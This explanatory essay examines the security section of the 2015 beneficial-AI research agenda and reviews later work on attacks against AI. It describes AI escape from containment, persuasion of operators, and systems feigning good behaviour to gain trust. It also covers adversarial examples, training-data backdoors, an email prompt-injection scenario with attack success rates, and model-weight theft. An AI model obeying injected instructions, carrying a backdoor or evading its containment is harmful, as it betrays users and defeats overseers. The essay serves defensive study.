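# Security in the 2015 research priorities for beneficial AI: attacks on AI, AI in cyber defence, and containment

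## What did the 2015 agenda say about security?

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark listed research problems that they believed would, if solved, make artificial intelligence (AI) more reliable and more useful to society. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Dewey was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology. They circulated the agenda in January 2015, and *AI Magazine* printed it at the end of the year.

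"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divides the technical work on making AI robust into four areas, one of which is computer security. This area covers protecting AI systems from attackers, using AI to defend computers in general, and building "containers" for highly capable AI systems that might themselves do harm. The two passages on security total about 500 words. Both appear in Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's version of 23 January 2015, in almost the same wording that *AI Magazine* later printed.

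### The conference, the letter and the survey

The agenda grew out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers excluded the press and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission, so the best public guide to what was discussed is the institute's programme, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). It lists sessions on the economy, on when and how human-level AI might arrive, on a possible "intelligence explosion" (machines improving themselves at an accelerating rate), and on law and ethics. It has no session on computer security, but the description of the intelligence explosion session includes the words "Containment problem?". The speakers in that session included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. This suggests that containment entered the agenda more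 through the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than through security engineering.

About a week later the institute released an open letter with the agenda attached. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has the same title as the agenda. On 11 January, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed. By the time *AI Magazine* printed the agenda there were over 8,000 signers, and the letter's page now shows 11,251. The letter is short and mentions computer security once, in a list of disciplines that runs from economics and law to formal methods. Press coverage did not dwell on security either. The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein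 in AI research* covered unemployment, Stephen Hawking's warnings and the damage that could follow if an AI system in charge of infrastructure broke down, but it did not mention hackers.

Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research, and the institute issued a call for proposals, as Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes. The call, the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), repeated the agenda's definitions and referred applicants to a longer companion document for the fullest list of example questions. This was the institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015), or "the survey". The survey reuses most of the agenda's text, adds many questions, and includes a request that potential grantees not be discouraged if their topic is missing.

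### Four areas, one of them about other people

The agenda has a short-term half and a long-term half, and the same four technical headings recur in both. Russell and colleagues defined them as follows:

- Verification: proving that a system has certain formally stated properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not behave in unwanted ways. ("Did I build the right system?")
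- Security: preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties".
- Control: keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

Security is the only one of the 2015 agenda's four research areas whose definition involves someone other than the builder, a person who acts intentionally and without permission. The agenda pairs each of the other three areas, verification, validity and control, with a question the builder would ask, and in each the problem is the builder's mistake. The agenda's example of a validity failure shows the difference. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible dumps its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. This happens because its designers wrote a bad instruction. If a stranger had broken into the machine and replaced a good instruction with that one,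 the vacuum cleaner would behave the same way, but it would be a security problem.

The agenda's definition of security is narrower than the security profession's ordinary usage because it requires intention. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *vulnerability* lists more than a dozen definitions, several of which include weaknesses that someone triggers by accident.

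### Some vocabulary, from one bug

The security passages use a few technical terms without explaining them. One of their examples, the Heartbleed bug of 2014, is simple enough to illustrate these terms.

OpenSSL is a free software library that many servers use to encrypt their connections. Its heartbeat function lets a computer check that the machine at the other end is still there. The computer sends a short message and a number giving the message's length, and the other machine sends the message back. The affected versions of OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one, so a client could send a single byte, state a length of many thousands, and get back its byte followed by the adjacent contents of the server's memory. OpenSSL (2014) announced the flaw on 7 April as a missing bounds check that could reveal up to 64 kilobytes of memory. The US government's alert, US-CERT's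 *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, added that an attacker could repeat the attack as often as necessary, and that the memory might contain login credentials and secret keys.

The missing check is the *vulnerability*. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, defines a vulnerability in *Vulnerability* as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. Here the obvious but unwritten policy was that strangers should not read the server's memory. The *exploit* is the heartbeat message with the false length, or a program that sends such messages. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines an exploit as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system.

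NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as all the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter it, affect it or extract data from it. On a server, these include the heartbeat function, the login page and the mechanism for software updates. Reducing the attack surface helps even against bugs that nobody has found yet. Users who could not upgrade OpenSSL at once could reduce theirs by following OpenSSL's suggestion to rebuild the library without the heartbeat function.

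A *threat model* is a statement of what is to be protected, from whom, and what the attacker can know and do. NIST's *threat modeling* covers both the attack side and the defence side of a system. For a public web server with Heartbleed, the things to protect are the keys and passwords in memory. The attacker is anyone on the internet who can open a connection. They can read OpenSSL's published source code and send any message any number of times, but have no physical access to the machine. The same missing check would still be a vulnerability on an isolated network where only two trusted administrators can connect, but fixing it would be much less urgent.

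### The short-term passage

Russell and colleagues began with attacks on AI, writing that AI systems will make up a growing share of the attack surface as they take on more critical roles. They gave no example. They then predicted that attackers will probably use AI and machine learning themselves.

The next paragraph, the longest, covers low-level protection, which means defence against flaws in the ordinary software and hardware on which an AI system runs. Russell and colleagues tied this closely to verification, since a program with fewer bugs gives an attacker less to exploit. Their example was SAFE, a project of the US military research agency DARPA to build a computer that checks rules about labelled data while programs run. They expected such machines to prevent many flaws like Heartbleed and the Bash bug, but not all flaws, because a proof holds only if the assumptions behind the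 specification are true. Because the added security costs money, they suggested using it first in safety-critical applications.

Heartbleed and the Bash bug are less alike than their pairing suggests. Heartbleed is a memory error that a computer can stop by blocking reads past the end of a message. Bash is a program that carries out typed commands. The Bash bug, which became public in September 2014, made it also carry out commands that an attacker had added to text it should only have stored. This involved no out-of-bounds read, so memory safety alone would not have limited the damage. Other features that Russell and colleagues hoped to see on such a platform, such as fault isolation (keeping a failure in one component from spreading), might have.

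Nothing in that paragraph is specific to AI, and a payroll server would benefit just as much from the same work. The argument is that AI systems inherit the weaknesses of the computers they run on, which is true and easy to forget.

"At a higher level", in the agenda's phrase, AI becomes a tool for the defence. Russell and colleagues named three uses and cited one work for each, none of them new even then:

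- Intrusion detection, where a program learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm at departures from it. The reference is Terran Lane's doctoral thesis of 2000.
- Malware analysis, the study of malicious software. The reference is an article of 2011 by Konrad Rieck and colleagues on analysing how malware behaves.
- Code analysis, the search for weaknesses in other programs. The reference is a paper of 2004 by Yuriy Brun and Michael Ernst, who used machine learning on records of program runs to find hidden errors.

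(For code analysis, the agenda uses the term "potential exploits", where a security engineer would probably have written "vulnerabilities".) This kind of defence can protect any computer, not just AI systems.

Russell and colleagues thought it "not implausible" that cyberattack "between states and private actors" would be a risk factor for harm from near-future AI systems. They gave this as a reason for research "on preventing harmful events", which is too broad to be much of a research topic. They did not distinguish an attack on an AI system from an attack carried out with one, though a defender would prepare for them quite differently.

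The other item is trust between networked AI systems, which will have to work out which of their neighbours to rely on. One of the cited works concerns wireless sensors, which can use a neighbour's past behaviour to estimate how far to trust its data. Reputation models make a similar estimate from the experience of many parties. In this case, both the sender and the receiver are AI systems. The receiver needs protection, and the sender may be the source of the false data, either because somebody has taken it over or because it was never trustworthy.

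### The long-term passage

Russell and colleagues began their discussion of the more distant future without predicting whether AI would make security harder or easier. It might make security harder, because systems will become more complex in construction and behaviour and because AI-based attacks "may be extremely effective". It might also make security easier, if machine learning and more reliable low-level systems leave well-defended computers much less vulnerable than those of 2015.

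The 2015 agenda says that "from a cryptographic perspective" the conflict between attackers and defenders appears to favour defenders, and that this may be a reason to pursue research on defence wholeheartedly. It gives no argument or reference for this. The usual argument is that a secret key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each additional bit doubles the work of an attacker who has to try them all, while the legitimate user hardly notices the extra computation. Unless somebody finds a mathematical shortcut, the defender can always increase this advantage by using a longer key. But this argument doesn't cover flaws like Heartbleed, a bug in a cryptographic library that let attackers read secret keys straight from memory without breaking any cipher. The agenda's remark is sound for well-designed encryption, but it may not hold for the software around the encryption, which was the source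 of much of the trouble in the short-term passage.

Russell and colleagues held that very general and capable systems will pose security problems of their own. They suggested that, if validity and control remain unsolved, it may be useful to build containers for AI systems that could behave badly in a less controlled environment, and cited a 2012 article by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If a container that works for any AI system proves too difficult, designers might develop one particular system and its container together, using what they know of the system's strengths and weaknesses to design the container. Anomaly detection and automated exploit-checkers (programs that look for a way through the defences before an adversary does) could help significantly. Russell and colleagues also expected that defending against attacks from "within" a system, as well as from outside, would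 raise fruitful questions for computer security.

That "within" changes the meaning of security. The heading's definition concerns *unauthorized parties* who manipulate an AI system. Containment concerns harm caused by the AI system itself. Its operators chose to run it, but they fear it will act on the world, or on them, in ways they did not permit.

Russell and colleagues could as easily have put containment under another heading. They introduced it as a precaution in case validity and control fail, which makes it a remedy for the builder's own mistakes. In the long-term passage on control, they also called for "reliable and secure test-beds" for AI systems at various levels of capability, and it is hard to see how a secure test-bed for a dangerous system would differ from a container.

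There is still a case for placing containment under security. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability does not depend on who violates the policy, or on whether they are inside or outside the system. If a program in a container can send data over a channel that the operators meant to close, the container has a vulnerability in the normal sense, and whatever the program does to use the channel is an exploit. The security profession's general vocabulary therefore covers containment quite well, but the agenda's one-line definition covers it only if "unauthorized parties" is stretched to include the AI system itself.

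### How the survey widened the gap

The survey keeps that one-line definition in its body text. Its table of contents adds the question that the agenda lacked, giving the short-term security section the subtitle "How can I prevent unauthorized access?"

An attacker can gain access to a system without manipulating it, for example by copying a server's keys through Heartbleed. Manipulation doesn't require special access either, since anyone can feed misleading material to a system that is open to the public. Neither term describes containment, where the operators worry that an AI system already inside will get out.

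Yet containment is where the survey's writers did all their new work on security. Their short-term section reproduces the agenda's three paragraphs and adds no questions. Their long-term section reproduces the agenda's two paragraphs and then continues for about three pages, entirely on containment, under five headings:

- Software containment. This covers programs that "box" an AI system and monitor it, from virtual machines (simulated computers inside real ones) to restrictions built into a programming language. Some of the questions are very down-to-earth. Could an AI system hide entries in its own log files by mixing in control characters? When is it safe to copy and paste from its output?
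- Psychological containment. Here the weak point is the human operator, whom an AI system might persuade to let it out. Suggested safeguards include psychological screening, surveillance of operators, staged false alarms, and a rule that critical decisions need two people. The writers pointed to the protection of nuclear weapons as a field to learn from.
- Hardware containment. A program on a disconnected computer might still signal to the outside through radio waves, vibrations or tiny changes in power consumption. The heading also includes the safe disposal of the hardware after shutdown.
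- Tripwires. These are alarms for an escape in progress, set off by unexpected use of memory or bandwidth, for instance, or by a program's changes to its own code beyond a certain limit. The possible responses range from automatic shutdown to an emergency plan at national level.
- Detecting intent to deceive. A system with harmful goals might behave well inside the container in order to gain trust. Researchers would therefore need to read its beliefs and goals from outside, and the writers thought such transparency "perhaps even more" important than containment itself.

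The survey also lists what a good container would need. It should prevent the system inside from having arbitrary effects on the world, be hard to disable by accident, and allow detailed inspection of the system. AI builders should also want to use it, so it must run their normal experiments without slowing them down much. The survey treats adoption by leading researchers as a key measure of success for containment software, which is sensible because even a perfect container does no good if laboratories don't use it.

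Security engineers already know about virtual machines, side channels and two-person rules, but reading a machine's goals is unfamiliar to them. The survey lists it under security only because containing a system may not reveal what that system intends.

### Three roles for AI

The two documents are much easier to understand if the reader identifies the role AI plays in each item. AI can be the thing to protect, the defender's tool or the possible adversary, and each role calls for a different threat model.

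| Role of AI | What needs protection | Who might attack | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing to protect | The AI system and the people who rely on it | People or states outside, or a networked system that sends false data | Attack surface, low-level protection, trust between systems |
| Defender's tool | Computers and networks of any kind | People or states outside | Intrusion detection, malware analysis, code analysis |
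| Possible adversary | Everything beyond the container, and the operators too | The AI system itself | Containers and the survey's five topics |

Attackers who use AI don't need a separate row, because the adversary is still a person or a state, only better equipped, and the AI is a tool with no aims the defender has to consider. An AI system trying to escape its container is different because the attack can happen without anyone outside wanting it.

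The same technique can also appear in more than one row. In the short-term passage, anomaly detection means monitoring a network for intruders, while in the long-term passage it means monitoring the AI system. The statistics may be similar, but an intruder has to learn from outside how the defences work, whereas a contained system might come across the code for the alarms that monitor it. The survey lists this risk as a topic for study.

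A single system can play all three roles. A program that searches a company's software for vulnerabilities, for example, is a defender's tool. It also needs protection, because anyone who steals its findings has a list of ways into the company. If the operators doubt the program's goals, the program is itself a possible adversary that holds this list. The program should be able to read as much of the company's code as possible to do its job, but a cautious operator would let it read as little as possible and keep it off the network.

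## How can an AI system itself be attacked, and what did the agenda leave out?

Russell and colleagues warned that AI systems would make up a growing share of the attack surface, but the only flaws they named, Heartbleed and the Bash bug, were in ordinary software. A system that learns from data has another kind of weakness. An attacker can lead it to wrong conclusions even when its code runs exactly as intended, so there is no missing check to add. Computer scientists had been writing about such attacks for more than ten years, and the agenda's definition of security easily covers them, but neither of its security passages mentions them.

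The agenda comes closest to discussing attacks on AI systems under long-term validity, where Russell and colleagues asked how learned concepts would hold up "in radically new contexts". They seem to have had in mind contexts that arise without anyone intending harm, whereas an attacker will deliberately choose the worst context available.

### Fooling a trained model

In 2006 Marco Barreno and four colleagues at Berkeley, Russell's university, published *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* They distinguished attacks that tamper with what a model learns from attacks that look for inputs the finished model gets wrong. A spammer, for instance, might flood a filter's training mail with misleading messages, or just test which wordings get through. Barreno's group also noted that an attacker can gain from false alarms as well as misses. If a filter blocks enough legitimate mail, its owner will switch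 it off.

They analysed mathematically a simple detector that flags anything far from the average of past data. Suppose it has seen *n* honest points, accepts every new point within a distance *R* of the average, and learns from whatever it accepts. An attacker who keeps submitting points at the edge of the accepted region moves the average by *R*/(*n* + 1) with the first point and slightly less with each later one. Moving it by a distance *D* takes about *n*(e^(*D*/*R*) − 1) points. With 1,000 honest points, it takes about 1,700 malicious ones to move the average by one radius and about 19,000 to move it by three. The attack always works eventually, but the more honest points the detector has seen, the more malicious ones the attacker needs. Language models seem to lack that protection, as the poisoning experiments below show.

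At the end of 2013, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, showed how to fool neural networks that recognise images. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Szegedy and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and had a computer search for a very small change to the pixels that would produce a wrong answer. The changes it found were too small for a person to see. Many of the altered images, now called adversarial examples, also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different images. An attacker who cannot see inside the target can therefore build a substitute network, find images that fool it, and try them on the target.

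A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, along with a much quicker way to produce the effect. They called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *x* is the image as a list of pixel values, *y* is its correct label, θ stands for the network's weights, and *J* is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The method uses only the sign of each rate and changes every pixel's value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the best-known example, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. It classified the altered photograph, which looks the same to a person, as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

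A linear classifier shows why such tiny changes matter. Suppose it takes images of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A certain picture of a cat has a total of +0.5. An attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but there are 10,000 of them, so the total falls by 1, from +0.5 to −0.5, and the classifier no longer answers "cat".

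Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth as far, because the effects of the pixel changes mostly cancel out. For *n* pixels with weights of average size *m*, the deliberate shift is ε*mn*, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. On an image of 100 pixels, the same attack would move the total by only 0.01.

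Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly over short distances because designers choose components that make them easy to train. In their view, this gives networks the same weakness as the simple classifier. Some researchers had previously blamed adversarial examples on the networks' complexity.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" appeared only two weeks before the Puerto Rico conference, so its absence from the agenda is understandable, but "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" had been out for a year. The omission was more in the agenda's text than in the wider programme, since one of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants funded the testing of learning systems. Researchers later extended the attack from image files to physical objects such as road signs.

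### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The developer of a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, collects much of the training material from the public web. An attacker can write documents that link a rare phrase, the trigger, to some unwanted behaviour, and put them where the developer's software is likely to collect them. The model then learns this link, which security engineers call a backdoor. The developer finds nothing wrong when testing the model, because no test happens to contain the trigger. After release, anyone who knows the phrase can produce the behaviour.

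Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%, to poison a model. If the model learns from 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments), the attacker would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On that assumption, larger training sets make poisoning harder, much as they do for Barreno's detector.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on correspondingly more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document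 contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

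Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that shapes a finished model's behaviour. They trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. One plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to ignore it. In Barreno's detector, by contrast, every legitimate data point pulls the average back.

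These experiments do not amount to a successful attack on a commercial assistant. Gibberish is easy to teach, and the models were far smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the main training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, whose trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. But a developer can no longer count on a large training set to dilute poisoned documents. Getting such documents into the data also looks feasible, since Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

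### Instructions hidden in data

Of the two bugs the agenda cites, the one in Bash turned out to be the better guide to later attacks. Bash ran commands hidden in text it should only have stored. Database programmers knew the same kind of flaw, in which a visitor types a command into a field meant for a name, and they have a reliable fix. The program first sends the database its command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, then sends the text separately as a value, so the database never runs the text as a command.

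A language model has no such separate channel. It reads the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Special markers can show where each part begins, and developers train models to take account of them. But the model learns to do this from examples, and it sometimes fails. Prompt injection exploits this failure to separate instructions from data. An attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. This became a serious problem with agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them send email, run code or click on web pages.

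*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the agent opens the inbox. One message looks like advertising but contains an instruction to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The text of both emails is now in the same input sequence as the user's request. If the attack works, the agent follows the instruction, and the user misses the deadline without seeing any sign of the attack.

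### Why reputation is not enough

The agenda touches on this problem in one sentence, where Russell and colleagues wrote that networked AI systems "will have to intelligently manage their trust". They cited two works on judging a sender by its past behaviour, one by Matthew Probst and Sneha Kasera (2007) on wireless sensors and one by Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra (2005) on reputation models.

In a simple model of this kind, a sender who has behaved well in *s* of *n* past exchanges gets a score of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A stranger starts at 1/2, and a sender with 98 good exchanges out of 98 scores 0.99. The model works quite well against a faulty sensor or a habitual liar.

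Reputation scores work badly against prompt injection because they estimate how likely a sender's statements are to be true, not whether the sender may give the agent orders. A weather service with a perfect record should be able to change an agent's forecast for tomorrow, but never to make the agent transfer money. The text an agent reads is also often written by someone other than the party with the reputation. A respected shop's website carries reviews by strangers, and a colleague's email may quote a letter from anyone.

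Current agents treat sources differently, but not always sensibly. *LivePI* (2026), a set of realistic tests for agents, compared several places where an attacker might plant instructions. Instructions in emails succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. Instructions in a group chat succeeded uniformly across all the models, even though a group chat is an unsafe source because any member can post there. The researchers attribute this result at least partly to the way the agent handles chat messages.

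It would help to record where each piece of text came from and what it may influence. The agenda's sentence could cover such a record, but the two works it cites are about scoring the senders.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition to attack AI agents, with 41 scenarios and 13 models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several model families, so an attacker does not have to start from scratch with each product.

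The rates do not directly measure the risk in everyday use. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers usually would not. But they got only one message per attack and could not adapt it to the agent's response. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its robustness to attack. In another benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), attackers compromised the agent in an average of 19.6% of attacked runs. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

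Anthropic's models have nevertheless improved a great deal on the company's own tests, which suggests that work aimed at this problem is effective. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an automated attacker that could adapt its attempts. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with the company's improved safeguards. The Decoder reported that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on pre-release tests published in July. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with the previous model, Opus 4.8. The Decoder also cited an admission by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

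Such figures depend heavily on the setting and on the number of tries. VentureBeat reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. Some situations must therefore be much harder to attack than others, which an average does not show.

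A score of zero also needs careful reading, because zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Even that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker looks for a different kind. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) described a commissioned test that found a 0.00% attack success rate against Anthropic's coding agent, after which the security researcher Johann Rehberger succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

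Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, shows how much a model's resistance to prompt injection still depends on where the malicious text appears. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation reported, but was more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in one situation, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies as text that users paste in themselves. Pasted text arrives in the user's own message, where a model has learned to expect instructions, so training it to distrust web pages does little to protect it there.

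### Stealing the model

An attacker can steal an AI system without manipulating it, by copying the model weights, which are the expensive result of training. The thief can then run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

A typical theft would begin with access to the company's systems, perhaps through a stolen password, a bribed employee or a flaw in a supplier's software. The thief then works toward an account or machine that can read the weights, copies them, and gets the very large file out unnoticed. Encrypting the stored file helps, but on ordinary hardware the weights have to be decrypted in memory whenever the model runs.

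In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, identified 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights. They sorted possible thieves into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states pursuing a top priority, and proposed a level of security to match each class. Their recommendations are mostly ordinary security practice, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and preparing for disloyal employees. They also recommended hardware that keeps weights encrypted even while the model is running. They judged that defending against the most capable states would take years of further work.

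An outsider can sometimes reconstruct a model just by using it, as Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). If the cat classifier above returned its exact totals, each answer would give one linear equation in its 10,000 weights, so 10,000 well-chosen images would reveal them all. Language models are harder to reconstruct. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered only one layer from each of two older OpenAI models, for less than $20.

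An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 showed how a theft can begin. Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup founded by former members of DOGE (the US government's short-lived Department of Government Efficiency), told Anthropic that its AI agents had got into the company's internal systems. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian news story based on reporting by The Washington Post, the agents got in after less than 12 hours of work by exploiting flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. Cathedral said they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and messages on Slack, Anthropic's internal chat service. Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026) also traced the break-in to vulnerabilities in business software.

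Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got in but said the damage was limited to some information from its IT, sales and personnel systems. The company said the intruders had not touched its model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had blocked the access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the same flaws. In its view, Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security.

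Each side had an interest in its version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic's customers trust it with their data, but their accounts are compatible on the main facts. Cathedral got the foothold, and neither account indicates that it got near the weights. Whether it could have gone further is unknown. According to Crónica Viva, Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the AI coding company Cognition, called the connection of outside applications to corporate systems an enormous problem for everyone.

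### Defences that raise the attacker's cost

Most defences for language models make attacks harder without ruling them out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 of them. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, where the users themselves try to get a model to break its developer's rules. The inventors of these defences had mostly tested them against fixed collections of known attacks and had often reported success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt to each defence. Their automated methods proposed an attack, scored the result, kept what worked and tried again, and they also held a competition with over 500 human participants. Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time. The results for several defences against prompt injection were:

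| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95%, compared with as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96%, compared with 2% for fixed attacks |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
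| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a harmless task and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The percentages come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every one.

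One objection is that Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker too many advantages. Their automated search had plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, received the detector's confidence score after each try. A criminal who plants text on a web page usually gets no such feedback. The researchers replied that security engineers normally assume a well-equipped attacker who knows the design, and that a defence offers no real security if it can be broken with a day's work on rented computers. That is the right standard for a claim that a defence is robust, but a weaker defence can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues considered detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

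Detectors also make a system less useful. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Anthropic faced a similar trade-off with jailbreaks in Opus 5.5 and chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it worked to reduce false alarms.

### Defences with a guarantee

Guarantees do exist for each kind of attack in this section, but they are narrow, and most are expensive.

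*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, proves a guarantee against adversarial examples. The method adds random noise of size σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original barely alters the collection of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If the most common answer has a share *p* of the votes, no change shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.84, that length is about 0.5.

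On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer against changes of up to that length for 49% of the images. Ordinary networks of the time classified about three-quarters correctly with no attacker. The guaranteed length is also very small, allowing each colour value to change by about a third of one brightness level if the change is spread evenly over a photograph of the usual size. The method also has to classify each image many times, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who puts a sticker on the object.

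In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi defended against poisoning by splitting the training data into separate portions, training one model on each and letting the models vote. A poisoned item lands in only one portion, so it can corrupt at most one vote. If the right answer wins by 150 votes to 100, an attacker needs at least 25 poisoned items to change the outcome. But each of those 250 models learns from only a 250th of the data, which makes it much weaker. On a standard set of small colour pictures, Levine and Feizi could protect half of the test images against nine inserted items. Nine is far fewer than 250 documents, and a language model trained on such a small part of its data would be little use.

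The most promising way to guarantee protection against prompt injection is to separate instructions from data, as databases can. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described a system that does this, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the emails or web pages, but it has no tools and can only return values to the program. The software that runs the program records where every value came from and checks that record against a set of rules before each action.

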